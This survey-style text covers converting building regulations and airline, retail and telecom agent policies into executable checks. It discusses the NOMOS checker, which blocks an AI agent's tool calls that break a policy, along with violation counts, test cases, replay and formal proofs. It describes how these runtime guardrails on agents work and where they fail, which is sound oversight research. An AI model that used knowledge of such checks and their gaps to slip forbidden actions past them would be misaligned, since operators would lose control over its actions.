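In the Norwegian standard, the exception immediately follows the requirement. Here the exception is in another part of the document, so an expert who marked up one sentence at a time would miss it.

NOMOS, the agent checker that Yu and colleagues built, stores each rule as a tuple, or fixed list of fields:

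$$r = (\text{id}, \text{type}, \text{tools}, \text{predicate}, \text{clause}).$$

Its version of the airline clause is:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| id | `AIR-AUTO-FBD-03` |
| type | `FORBIDDEN` |
| tools | `update_reservation_flights` |
| predicate | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" |

If the agent calls the flight-update function for a basic economy reservation, NOMOS blocks the call and gives the agent the rule's id and the original sentence. An airline manager could read this rule and compare it with the policy without understanding the underlying code.

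The simple format limits what a rule can express, because each rule has only one predicate, which must come from a fixed vocabulary. Yu and colleagues prepared 34 predicates for three τ²-bench domains, each with code to evaluate it. The fixed vocabulary prevents a language model from inventing conditions that no program can test, but a rule cannot express the cabin exception unless an engineer adds a predicate that covers it. Without one, the rule blocked some upgrades that the policy allows, and the researchers' own hand-written rule had the same fault.

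The "type" field distinguishes prohibitions from preconditions. A prohibition blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its predicate is true. When the checker has all the facts, an author can use either one: forbidding changes to basic economy tickets is equivalent to requiring that the ticket be in some other class. They give different results when a fact is missing:

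| What the trace shows | Prohibition: the ticket is basic economy | Precondition: the ticket is in another class |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Block | Block |
| Ordinary economy | Allow | Allow |
| No lookup of the reservation | Allow | Block |

A building checker can return "unknown" and wait for the architect, but NOMOS has to allow or block each call as it arrives. Yu and colleagues' compiler uses preconditions mainly for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, and it made this clause a prohibition. A precondition would be safer here. If a fact were missing, the precondition would block the call, and the agent would need only one extra step to look up the reservation before trying again. The prohibition could let a forbidden change through.

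### Rules that language models write

Language models can now do much of the translation. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models wrote Python checks for use in Revit. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) reports that a person still had to run the scripts and correct errors.

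Alnuzha and Bloch automated more of the process. Their Revit add-in lets a designer request a check in ordinary language, then looks for a suitable rule in its library. In a test with six stored rules and 30 differently worded requests, it found the right rule every time. If the library has no suitable rule, Google's gemini-3-pro-preview writes one in C#. If the code doesn't compile, the add-in sends the error messages back to the model, which has up to three attempts in total. The designer then inspects the results and decides whether to save the rule.

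They tested this by requesting four new rules five times each:

| Requested rule | Working rules out of five |
|---|---|
| Concrete beams have a span-to-depth ratio below 20 | 5 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches wide | 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outwards | 3 |
| Bathroom doors do not hit furniture or plumbing fixtures | 1 |

Of the 20 attempts, 14 (70%) succeeded. The success rate was 100% for the two rules based on simple parameters, and 60% and 20% for the two that required spatial reasoning. The code never compiled in only one of the six failures. In the other five, it ran normally but gave wrong answers, so the designer has to compare the results with a building whose faults are already known.

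The 60% figure may be too high. Every bathroom door in the test building opened outwards, so a faulty rule that passed every door would have looked correct. Alnuzha and Bloch suggest adding deliberate violations to a test model, which would expose a rule like that.

The paper attributes the spatial failures to a basic limitation of language models, but a test of one model on two spatial rules can't establish that. The add-in also sent compiler errors back to the model but never reported wrong answers, so the model had no chance to correct them. Newer models would probably do better, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

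Alnuzha and Bloch also describe a 2026 system that uses the older language model BERT, grammar checks and human review to translate Chinese building clauses into SHACL. It was less accurate on clauses with nested conditions and had trouble with clauses that relied on technical knowledge outside the text. According to Solihin and Eastman, the e-PlanCheck team gathered such unwritten knowledge by interviewing the people responsible for each rule.

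For agent policies, Yu and colleagues gave their extraction model, gemma-4-26B, a narrower task. It chooses a condition from the fixed vocabulary and the functions to guard, and ordinary code then decides whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were backwards, blocking the permitted case. The model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so the researchers ran it five times and kept the rules that appeared in most runs. The airline policy took 40 model calls and produced 10 rules after automatic tests.

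### Training a model with reinforcement learning

Another approach is to train a small model specifically for building codes. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B on 732 examples, each pairing a Singapore regulation with a working Python script. They removed the contents of each function, leaving a "code skeleton" with the names, inputs and arrangement of the functions and classes. A programmer would then add the details, such as how to find a door in the building model.

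In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the skeletons in 664 of the examples. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. For each regulation, the model wrote 16 skeletons, and software compared the set of components in each one, $G$, with the set in the correct skeleton, $C$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|G \cap C|}{|G \cup C|}.$$

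If the two skeletons have three components each and share two of them, the score is $2/4 = 0.5$. A skeleton lost one point if it was not valid Python and three if it was far too short. When Shi and colleagues removed these penalties, the model began to produce invalid code and functions that did nothing.

Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of structural edits needed to correct a skeleton by 21.3%, from 29.24 to 23.00. A finer measure, the number of edits to individual pieces of text, fell by 41.0%. Both reductions depend on the starting point. With more first-stage training and no reinforcement learning, the model averaged 24.38 structural edits. The best model with reinforcement learning averaged 22.24, only about 9% fewer.

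The trained Mistral model also beat five larger models (GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen-3-Max, and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.5) on every measure, but the comparison favoured it. It had trained on hundreds of examples from the same building codes, while the larger models saw only one or two examples per regulation. The scoring also penalised functions that did the right job under a different name, which rewarded knowledge of the Singapore team's naming conventions. The larger models are also no longer the latest.

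The study does not show that the method produces correct rules. Its skeletons contain no working code, so Shi and colleagues could not run them on a building. After reinforcement learning, a skeleton still had an average of 18.6 functions and classes that the correct version lacked, down from 21.6 before. They suggest that future training could reward code for passing tests on building models, which would measure more directly whether a rule works.

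### Storing a rule or reading the clause again

A language model can also skip the stored rule and read the policy each time it checks something. Yu and colleagues compared this approach with hand-written and model-written rules on the 50 τ²-bench airline tasks, using gemma-4-26B as the agent:

| Method | Preparation | Checker's model calls in 250 conversations | Success in one attempt | Success in all five attempts |
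|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | None | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Hand-written rules | An engineer's time | 0 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Rules written by gemma-4-26B | 40 model calls | 0 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| A model checks each database change against a policy checklist | Writing the checklist | 347 | 47.2% | 38.0% |

The three checking methods performed similarly. The hand-written rules had a lower one-attempt score than the rules Gemma wrote, and no other difference from Gemma's rules in the table was statistically significant. The percentages measure how often the agent completed its task, so they don't show which method enforced the policy most accurately.

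A rule's transparency depends more on its format than on who wrote it. People wrote the rules for Singapore's e-PlanCheck in C++, which few fire officers could review. A language model wrote the NOMOS airline rules, but each one includes the policy sentence and a readable condition. A model that rereads the clause for every check can explain its decision, but the company has no fixed rule to inspect beforehand.

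Stored rules also give more repeatable results. Alnuzha and Bloch ran their successful new rules on different building models and got correct results without calling the language model again. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge calls that NOMOS had refused, it correctly accepted three cabin upgrades for basic economy customers, then rejected a fourth because it misread the same clause. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a company would have to expect this kind of inconsistency. However, a mistake in a stored rule recurs every time the rule is applied.

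The cheapest method depends on how often the policy changes and how many actions the company has to check. Yu and colleagues' test used 347 checking calls, or about 1.4 per conversation, so writing the airline rules, which took 40 calls, used about as many calls as checking 29 conversations. This comparison ignores differences in call length and the work of preparing the 34 predicates. Writing the rules cost only $1.02 even with a more powerful commercial model, so stored rules would soon be cheaper for a busy airline.

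Rereading the clause for each check makes more sense when a designer will use the rule once, or when nobody has managed to encode the clause. Alnuzha and Bloch describe a building checker by Iversen and Huang (2026) that works this way. In a test on 130 clauses of Norway's building regulations, it handled geometric requirements without extra information in the building model. But it repeats the whole process for every check, and it doesn't distinguish missing data from a violation.

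## Testing translated rules before they are enforced

A translated rule can look right to a careful reader and still be unusable. Under the retail policy in τ²-bench, the agent must authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. A language model turned that clause into a rule that blocked every function until the customer was authenticated. The blocked functions included the only two that can authenticate a customer, so the agent could never have called any function. Yu and colleagues caught this fault before they enforced the rule. Other faults appear only when a rule runs on real cases, and even those runs miss some.

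### Test models with known verdicts

The usual way to test a rule is to run it on cases whose correct verdict is already known. The *Developer Guide* from buildingSMART, the organisation that maintains IFC, requires a set of such cases for every rule in the online service that validates IFC files. The rule's developer must supply small IFC files, including at least one that complies with the rule and enough non-compliant ones to cover every scenario in it. Each file name begins with "pass" or "fail", so anyone who later changes the code can rerun the files and see whether a verdict has changed. The service checks the quality of IFC data, not compliance with building regulations, but the method suits both.

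For the Norwegian slope clause, which allows 1:20 in general and 1:12 for routes under 3 metres, a set of test cases could look like this:

| Route | Correct verdict | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m long, slope 1:20 | Pass | Reading "at most 1:20" as "less than 1:20" |
| 10 m long, slope 1:15 | Fail | Applying the short-ramp limit to every route |
| 2 m long, slope 1:15 | Pass | Leaving out the exception |
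| 2 m long, slope 1:12 | Pass | Rounding 1:12 down to 0.083 |
| 3 m long, slope 1:15 | Fail | Reading "less than 3 metres" as "up to 3 metres" |
| 10 m long, slope 1:8 | Fail | Passing long ramps because the exception doesn't apply to them |

Some regulators do this on a larger scale. California, Florida and RESNET (an American body that sets home energy rating standards) certify energy-code software by testing it on many representative cases, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2023). The department lists drawbacks, including that a large set of cases is hard to define and that the tests don't cover exceptional cases.

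### Functions that worked only on familiar buildings

Architects' models are often messier than small test files. Fuchs and colleagues measured how much this matters when a language model writes the rules. They divided their 12 building models into three groups of four. For each of the 16 rules, they gave the first group to an agent running on GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, along with a list of the objects that Solibri had flagged in each building. The agent wrote a Python function, ran it and revised it, with up to 15 rounds per attempt.

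The software then ran the function on the second group. Another agent diagnosed any errors and gave the first agent a hint without revealing the correct answers. The first agent could then try twice more. The last four buildings were used only for the final test.

The score was F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of objects the function correctly flagged, *FP* the number it wrongly flagged and *FN* the number it missed. A score of 1 means that the function flagged exactly the same objects as Solibri. The table gives the average over the rules in each of Solihin and Eastman's classes:

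| Rules | First group (training) | Second group (validation) | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1: stated values | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Class 2: easily derived values | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Class 3: extra geometry | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All 16 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

In the final test, four functions scored perfectly and six scored zero. Two of the perfect scores are based on only two faulty objects each, so the results for individual rules are rough.

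The slab-thickness function shows that a good score can be misleading. Slabs had to be between 0.3 and 1 metre thick, and the function scored 1.00 on the first two groups and 0.00 in the final test. The final buildings included a model that gave the thickness under the German label "Dicke", which the function didn't check. None of the slabs in the second group broke the rule, so a function that never flagged anything would also have scored 1.00 there. buildingSMART's requirement for failing files guards against this problem.

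Seven functions failed because they used rough geometric shortcuts, such as treating an object as a box, that did not work on new shapes. But the function that fits a wheelchair turning circle into a room scored 1.00, even though its rule is in class 3. Fuchs and colleagues explain that fitting a circle into a floor plan requires no assumptions about how the architect built the model.

The scores measure agreement with Solibri, not with a building code. One Solibri rule is meant to find objects wrongly placed inside a room, but it also flags rooms that don't properly touch the slab below. The agent had to guess this from examples, so some low scores may reflect Solibri's hidden conditions more than poor programming. GLM-4.7 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one would probably score higher.

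### Faults visible in the rule itself

Some faults are detectable without any test cases. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' checker, looks for them in the third of its four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records the section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks each candidate and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
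4. **Materialize.** Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

The Resolve pass uses the candidate rule, the list of functions with their arguments, and two tables that an engineer prepares, but not the policy text. One table lists the functions that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition needs.

For the authentication rule, let $T$ be the set of functions that the rule blocks until the agent has authenticated the customer, and let $E$ be the set of functions that can authenticate a customer. In the retail tasks, $E$ contains two functions, one that finds a customer by email address and one that uses name and postcode. The language model had put every function in $T$. To lift the block, the agent needed a function in $E$, but the rule blocked those too. Resolve fixes this by removing them:

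$$T_{\text{new}} = T \setminus E.$$

The rule that NOMOS finally enforced covers ten functions, such as cancelling an order, and the agent can look up the customer first.

Yu and colleagues counted the structural defects in 79 airline candidates and 53 retail candidates:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the function that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
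| The condition needs an argument that the function doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No function in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all functions" and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

Resolve repaired five candidates in each domain and rejected the other 24 airline and two retail candidates. The model read each clause five times, so one mistake could count several times, and the percentages don't show how much of a policy it misread (37% for airline, for example). Most of the remaining candidates were duplicates, which the compiler merged, leaving ten airline rules and five retail rules.

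An experiment with a separate set of candidates gives a better idea of what would happen without the checks. With all the checks off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules and five retail rules, but eight of the airline rules and three of the retail rules could never have worked. With the checks on, it produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, and none had these faults.

A stronger language model made similar mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate airline rules needed an argument that the function didn't have. Another rule required authentication before any of the 14 airline functions could run, but none of those functions can authenticate anyone, so the rule would have blocked every call.

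The check for rules that block their own solution examines only one rule at a time. Suppose one rule blocks function A until the agent has used B, and another blocks B until the agent has used A. Each rule is fine alone, but together they block both functions permanently. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning.

### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still forbid the wrong action. Under τ²-bench's telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending the customer a payment request. In an early version, NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

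Yu and colleagues detected the mistake by replaying old conversations. They had recordings of the agent working without a checker, and they selected the calls from conversations in which it had completed its task. For each combination of a rule and a function, they calculated

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{calls the rule would have refused}}{\text{all calls to that function}}.$$

A good rule should seldom refuse calls in successful conversations, so the researchers flagged any combination with a refusal rate of at least 90%. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. About half of the successful telecom conversations included a payment request, so the rule would have disrupted many of them at the decisive step.

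The compiler had also applied this condition to the function that resumes a suspended phone line. The condition was correct there and blocked none of the 44 calls to that function. An engineer should therefore remove the rule from payment requests and keep it for phone lines.

Replay takes little work or compute because the recordings already exist and no language model has to run. But it can reveal only false blocks, so a rule that never refused anything would pass. It also can't test a function that no successful conversation used, such as the airline function that sends compensation certificates.

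A high refusal rate can be harmless, too. The airline's confirmation rule would have refused five of six bookings. Most refusals of this kind happened because the agent made a second change after a single confirmation. With the checker running, the agent could have asked the customer again, but a recording can't show whether it would have.

The payment rule is the only faulty rule that replay has caught so far, and the researchers developed replay in response to that rule. It is therefore unclear how many other faulty rules replay would find.

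### A valid rule that reached past its clause

The 90% threshold catches a rule that is wrong almost every time, but can miss one that is wrong only in certain cases. The airline rule for basic economy tickets, for example, wrongly blocked some cabin upgrades but passed both the structural checks and the replay.

In the successful conversations, all 15 attempts that this rule refused were to change only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were false blocks. A language model acting as judge objected to the other 11 attempts, but for reasons that the rule doesn't cover, such as the payment method. The replay didn't flag anything, because all the airline rules together would have refused only 31 of the 43 flight updates (72%).

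Comparing the compiled rules with the researchers' hand-written rules didn't reveal the fault either, because both sets made the same mistake about upgrades. The compiled rules would have refused 228 of the recorded airline calls, and the hand-written rules would have refused all 228 too, which made the compiled rules look perfectly accurate.

One test case would have exposed the error. In that case, a basic economy customer keeps the same flights and asks for business class, and the correct verdict is "allow". Whoever writes the test cases has to notice the separate clause about cabins, so they should work from the whole policy and preferably should not have written the rule themselves.

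Shang and colleagues produced test cases for agents on a larger scale. They generated some requests that should lead to permitted calls and others that should lead to violations, then gave them to an agent that hadn't seen the policy. They labelled the calls the agent actually proposed, because a request meant to cause a violation may not cause one. For the final evaluation, they used 254 separate scenarios with human-reviewed tests.

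### What the violation counts measure

Yu and colleagues next ran the agent with the compiled rules in force. If they had used the same rules to count violations, the checker would have looked almost perfect by definition. They instead used separate hand-written sets of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, and applied them to conversations with and without the checker:

| | Without checker | With checker |
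|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes to the database | 353 | 116 |
| Airline: changes that broke an encoded clause | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Airline: tasks completed without such a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes to the database | 611 | 582 |
| Retail: changes that broke an encoded clause | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Retail: tasks completed without such a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

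Under the more lenient reading of the confirmation clause, the violation rate also fell substantially in both domains, but the retail gain in the last row almost disappeared.

The airline agent didn't avoid violations only by doing less. With the checker, it made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks. In retail, the number of changes hardly fell. The same airline rules also cut the violation rate of a different agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 86.9% to 7.1%. That agent made only 28 changes with the checker, so the 7.1% figure is imprecise.

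The rates depend heavily on which clauses the hand-written rules cover. When the researchers audited 160 calls, they found three retail violations that these rules had missed: a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. They added two hand-written rules for these, and the retail violation rate with the checker rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The compiled rules didn't cover the clauses behind these two rules, which account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

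There are probably more omissions, since the compiler extracted rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's 12.

The hand-written rules also produced false positives. They wrongly counted ten cabin changes as violations, and none of these broke any other encoded clause. Without them, the airline rate before the checker would have been 63.5%.

### What a proof can establish

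Test cases cover only the situations that someone thought to include, but formal verification can cover every possible input. An engineer writes a specification of the required behaviour in a mathematical language, and software then proves that a program meets it.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. According to Yu and colleagues, Cedar's analysis software then checks for rules that conflict or have no effect. This can find problems between rules that testing each rule alone would miss.

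But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. It doesn't show that the specification captures what its author meant (Amster and Baker, 2026, *claimcheck*). Suppose an engineer specifies the airline clause as "refuse every flight update for a basic economy reservation". A program that does exactly this is provably correct, yet it wrongly refuses every cabin upgrade because the specification itself is mistaken.

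*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines what a correct translation would be. Applied to an agent policy, let $I$ be the set of actions that the policy's author intends to allow, and $F$ the set that the formal rule allows. The rule is

$$\text{sound if } F \subseteq I, \qquad \text{complete if } I \subseteq F,$$

and correct if it is both. An unsound rule causes missed violations, and an incomplete one causes false blocks. The basic economy rule is incomplete because it excludes permitted upgrades. The formula from *Soteria* that let insured customers cancel for any reason is unsound. Software can often compare two formal rules, but it can't prove that $F$ equals $I$, because $I$ exists only in the author's mind.

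Specifications often contain mistakes, even when people treat them as the correct answer. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark in which language models write programs and prove them correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In 21 problems, the benchmark's specification was based on a misreading of the written description. In ten it was too strict or too loose, and in four it left out unusual cases. Some specifications also contained a condition that every program satisfies, because Lean grouped "and" and "implies" differently than the specification's author expected. Proving such a condition doesn't show that a program is correct.

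One partial remedy is to translate the specification back into English. In Amster and Baker's tool, one language model writes this translation without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation and the original guarantee the same thing. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a similar clause-by-clause comparison in both directions.

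This should catch a reversed rule such as the one for payment requests. It might not catch the error in the basic economy rule, which would come back as something like "flight updates are forbidden for basic economy tickets", because that closely matches the original sentence and the permission to change cabin is elsewhere in the policy. The judge would need to compare the translation with the whole document.

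A proof also relies on the code that evaluates each condition. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an airline policy for PCAS, a checker with formal guarantees. Some of the policy's conditions search the conversation for words from a fixed list. If a customer agrees in words that aren't on the list, PCAS can reach the wrong verdict even when it applies its logic correctly.

### Comparing rules with real outcomes

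Engineers can also compare a rule with decisions that other people have made. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) did this with the Korean law that defines small and medium-sized firms. A firm's status depends mainly on its average revenue. New limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Listed firms state their status in their annual reports, and Bae collected 10,901 such statements from 1,677 firms.

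Bae's hand-written program agreed with 89.1% of them. For 2015–2017, agreement was 83–86% without the transitional provision and 89–90% with it. The provision isn't in the main text of the law, so a programmer could easily overlook it. Anyone who missed it would probably also leave it out of the test cases they wrote.

The records also helped with a sentence that didn't make clear whether firms that lost their transitional status in 2018 could then have the ordinary three-year grace period. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the statements, and 130 of these fit the reading that denies the grace period. A firm that says it no longer qualifies gives up tax and other benefits, which makes its statement more credible. Still, the statements show how firms applied the law, and a court could interpret it differently.

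Rules that language models wrote also looked better when Bae compared them with the hand-written program than with the records. In an exploratory analysis of Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplying a fuller set of legal provisions instead of a short fixed list improved agreement with the program by 2.1 percentage points, but agreement with the records by only 0.6. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a model that reproduces Bae's reading more faithfully also reproduces the mistakes in that reading.

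The records are imperfect evidence because firms assess their own status, and most of those that consistently fit the less common reading had repeated the previous year's sentence. Bae's software also misread about 2% of the statements at first. The two readings were split 104 to 113 before Bae corrected these labels, and 59 to 130 afterward. A small error rate can therefore matter a lot when only a few cases decide the question.

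A disagreement with the records doesn't necessarily mean the rule is wrong, either. Bae examined a sample of the remaining disagreements, and most seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned the firm, rather than from a misreading of the law.

A city could compare a translated building rule's results with past permit decisions, and an airline could compare the results of an agent's rule with cases that experienced employees handled. If employees often granted upgrades to basic economy customers, those cases would expose a rule that wrongly forbids such upgrades. But if employees often waived baggage fees out of kindness, a correct rule about fees would look wrong, so someone has to investigate each pattern of disagreement before changing the rule.

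### Choosing tests for a rule

The methods perform differently on the three faulty agent rules. Yu and colleagues' results show how the structural checks and the replay handled the payment and upgrade rules, and that the structural checks caught the authentication rule. The other entries are inferences.

| Test | Rule that blocks authentication | Rule that blocks payment requests | Rule that blocks upgrades |
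|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Replay of successful conversations | Would find | Found | Missed |
| Cases with known verdicts | Would find if a customer logs in | Would find if a bill is overdue | Would find only if a customer requests an upgrade |
| Proof | Would find if the specification requires a way to log in | Would find if the specification is correct | Would find only if the specification allows upgrades |
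| Past employee decisions | Would probably find | Would probably find | Would find if employees granted upgrades |

Structural checks take milliseconds, so they should run first to discard rules that can't work. Test cases take more effort, but they can include forbidden actions and so reveal violations that a rule misses, which replaying successful conversations can't do. A proof is most useful after the test cases have exposed errors in the specification. The company has to retest the affected rules whenever the policy changes, so it should store the test cases with the rules, as buildingSMART does.

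## Supplying the facts a rule needs

A rule can pass all its tests and still give wrong results on a real design, because the design may lack a fact the rule reads. For example, an architect's model may contain doors but no labels showing which are exits. A correct rule about the distance to the nearest exit would then either fail every room or check nothing.

Semantic enrichment derives facts that a model implies but does not state, and adds them so that a rule can use them. People otherwise do this by hand. *Connecting research on semantic enrichment of BIM* (Bloch, 2022) reports that Solibri users had to specify the type of each space, the number of exits and the fire compartments themselves. The facts a model does state can also be wrong. Bloch mentions a design program that exported a steel bearing plate as a beam.

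### Seven steps before a one-line test

A security room is a reinforced concrete room that protects people from blasts, shrapnel and chemical weapons. Every new home in Israel must have one or share a larger one with the other apartments on its floor. The rooms must be stacked in a vertical shaft, and at least 70% of each room's walls must continue down to the building's foundations. Bloch, Katz and colleagues automated the check for the 70% requirement in *Automated Model Checking for Topologically Complex Code Requirements* (2019).

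Their final rule is a single comparison: the room's support ratio must be at least 70%. No architect's model contains that ratio, so the software has to work it out in seven steps:

1. Find every enclosed space, and create an object for any space that the designer did not model.
2. Identify the security rooms.
3. Link each security room to its walls.
4. Find the walls or foundations that support each wall.
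5. Where a wall stands on a foundation, calculate how much of the wall's cross-section the foundation supports.
6. Where a wall stands on another wall, calculate how much of it rests on the supported part of the lower wall.
7. Add up the results for each room:

$$\text{support ratio} = \frac{\text{supported cross-section of the room's walls}}{\text{total cross-section of the room's walls}}.$$

The sixth step repeats floor by floor, so an opening in a basement wall lowers the ratio of every room above it.

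Bloch and colleagues tried this on a building in Tel Aviv with eight residential floors and one shared security room on each. Openings for parking had already reduced the support ratio to 78%. The building had a construction permit and, as expected, the software passed every room. They then added two faults to the model. They changed one concrete wall on floor four to masonry blocks, which do not count as support, and cut an opening 123 centimetres wide in another wall on floor six.

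| Floors | North wall (m²) | East wall (m²) | South wall (m²) | West wall (m²) | Support ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support, for comparison | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 100% | – |
| 1–3 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 78.0% | Pass |
| 4–5 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 70.2% | Pass |
| 6–8 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 64.3% | Fail |

The software's results matched the researchers' manual calculations for every room. Floor four passed by only about a hundredth of a square metre, so a slight error in drawing a wall could have made it fail.

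This shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often it would. The security rooms in this one building were nearly identical, and the researchers chose the violations themselves. The model also contained several things that they had not foreseen when they wrote the enrichment rules using simple laboratory models:

- Some walls poked up through the floor slabs above them.
- The designers had modelled the foundations as floors.
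- Revit left walls with openings out of one type of IFC export.
- In the parking levels, some openings were gaps between two separate wall sections, so one wall could rest on two others. The rules had assumed that each wall rested on one.

Any of these could make a correct 70% rule give the wrong result. For example, if the software searched only for objects labelled as foundations, it would find none, calculate a support ratio of zero and fail a room that complies. A skilled professional team made this model, so models of other buildings are likely to contain similar surprises.

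### Inference rules and machine learning

Bloch and colleagues used machine learning to identify the security rooms, and they used if-then rules for most of the other steps. One rule states that if a concrete wall touches a footing, the footing supports the wall. Their software, SeeBIM, applies all the rules to every pair of objects and repeats this until a full round adds nothing new, which lets it work out what supports what from the foundations up.

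An expert can read and correct an inference rule, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same model. Inference rules work well for objects with distinctive shapes. Bloch describes a set of rules that correctly identified every part in a computer model of a concrete bridge. Rooms are harder to identify because most are box-shaped. *Comparing machine learning and rule-based inferencing for semantic enrichment of BIM models* (Bloch and Sacks, 2018) found that inference rules were unsuitable for identifying types of room in apartments, but that machine learning could do it.

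| Task | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a room is a security room | Decision forest, in which many decision trees vote | 96.6% |
| Identify types of room in apartments | Neural network | 82% |
| Choose among nine types of room in apartments | Graph neural network | 79% |

The last result comes from *Exploring graph neural networks for semantic enrichment* (Wang, Sacks and Yeung, 2022), which used 224 apartment layouts. A graph neural network treats each room as a point and links related rooms, so it can use a room's neighbours to help infer its function. The three studies used different data and categories, so the table doesn't show which method is best. Newer models would probably do better on all three tasks, but Alnuzha and Bloch point out that such methods need large sets of labelled designs and researchers have often tested them on only one type of building.

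The 96.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because if one room in eight is a security room, a program that always answers "not a security room" is right 87.5% of the time. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the classifier makes. If it labels a bedroom as a security room, the checker will probably report a false violation, which the architect will notice. But if it misses a real security room, the checker never applies the 70% rule to that room, and nobody sees a warning.

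Labelling exits involves a similar risk. If an algorithm labels an ordinary door as an exit, the checker may measure too short an escape route and pass a dangerous design. *Semantic Enrichment of a BIM Model Using Revit* trained three algorithms to label doors in high-rise apartment buildings, with precision and recall between 0.87 and 0.90. In one test building with 94 samples, the algorithms found every exit and made five or six minor errors.

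Small error rates add up. Suppose a classifier labels each room correctly with probability 0.966, and its errors are independent. The chance that it labels all eight rooms in an apartment correctly is

$$0.966^8 \approx 0.76.$$

At 79% accuracy per room, the chance would be only about 15%. But the errors are probably not independent. The Tel Aviv building repeats its floor plan, so a classifier that mislabels a room on one floor will probably mislabel it on the others. Some errors also don't affect the outcome of a given clause. The 70% rule, for example, gives the same result if the classifier confuses a kitchen with a bathroom.

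### Asking designers to state the facts

Another approach is to tell designers in advance what their models must include. The Information Delivery Specification (IDS) is a buildingSMART standard for writing such requirements in a form that software can check. It covers text and numbers rather than geometry (van Berlo and Fischer, 2023, *IDS*). For example, a city could require every door to have a property stating whether it is a fire exit. An architect who forgot the property would get a message about it before the compliance check began. The magazine Construction Management reports that IDS has become a final buildingSMART standard.

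*Advancing Semantic Enrichment Compliance in BIM* (2025) divides information requirements into explicit, implicit and unsupported ones. An explicit requirement concerns data stored directly in the model, such as a door's fire rating. An implicit one depends on a derived value or a relationship, such as the support ratio of a security room, and is harder to express in IDS.

The study also ran the same IDS requirements on the same model of a 15,000-square-metre office building in five programs and got inconsistent results. When a requirement covered both columns and walls, BIMcollab checked only the columns. Solibri couldn't check information about the project as a whole. Some programs listed only the objects that passed and others only those that failed, which made the results hard to compare. Later versions may fix these faults. A more basic limit is that IDS can confirm that a door has a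 fire rating but not that the rating is accurate.

Alnuzha and Bloch, citing Amor and Dimyadi, criticise IDS because it moves the manual work from the checker to the designer. The objection is fair, but its strength depends on which fact the designer must supply. It is reasonable to ask an architect to label the exit doors, because the architect already knows which they are and one label can serve many clauses. Asking for the support ratio would make the architect do the whole calculation by hand, and the checker would have to rely on a number from the person whose work it was checking.

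### What a tool call leaves out

An agent checker has to find facts that the agent's call doesn't state. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) traces a call to cancel an airline reservation. The call contains only the reservation ID, 3RK2T9. Earlier in the conversation, the customer had given a user ID, explained that the booking was a mistake and agreed to the cancellation.

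To decide whether the airline policy permits a cancellation, a checker needs all of these facts:

| Fact | Where the checker can find it |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The user ID in the customer's message, compared with the reservation |
| Whether the customer agreed | The customer's reply after the agent described the cancellation |
| Why the customer wants to cancel | The customer's message |
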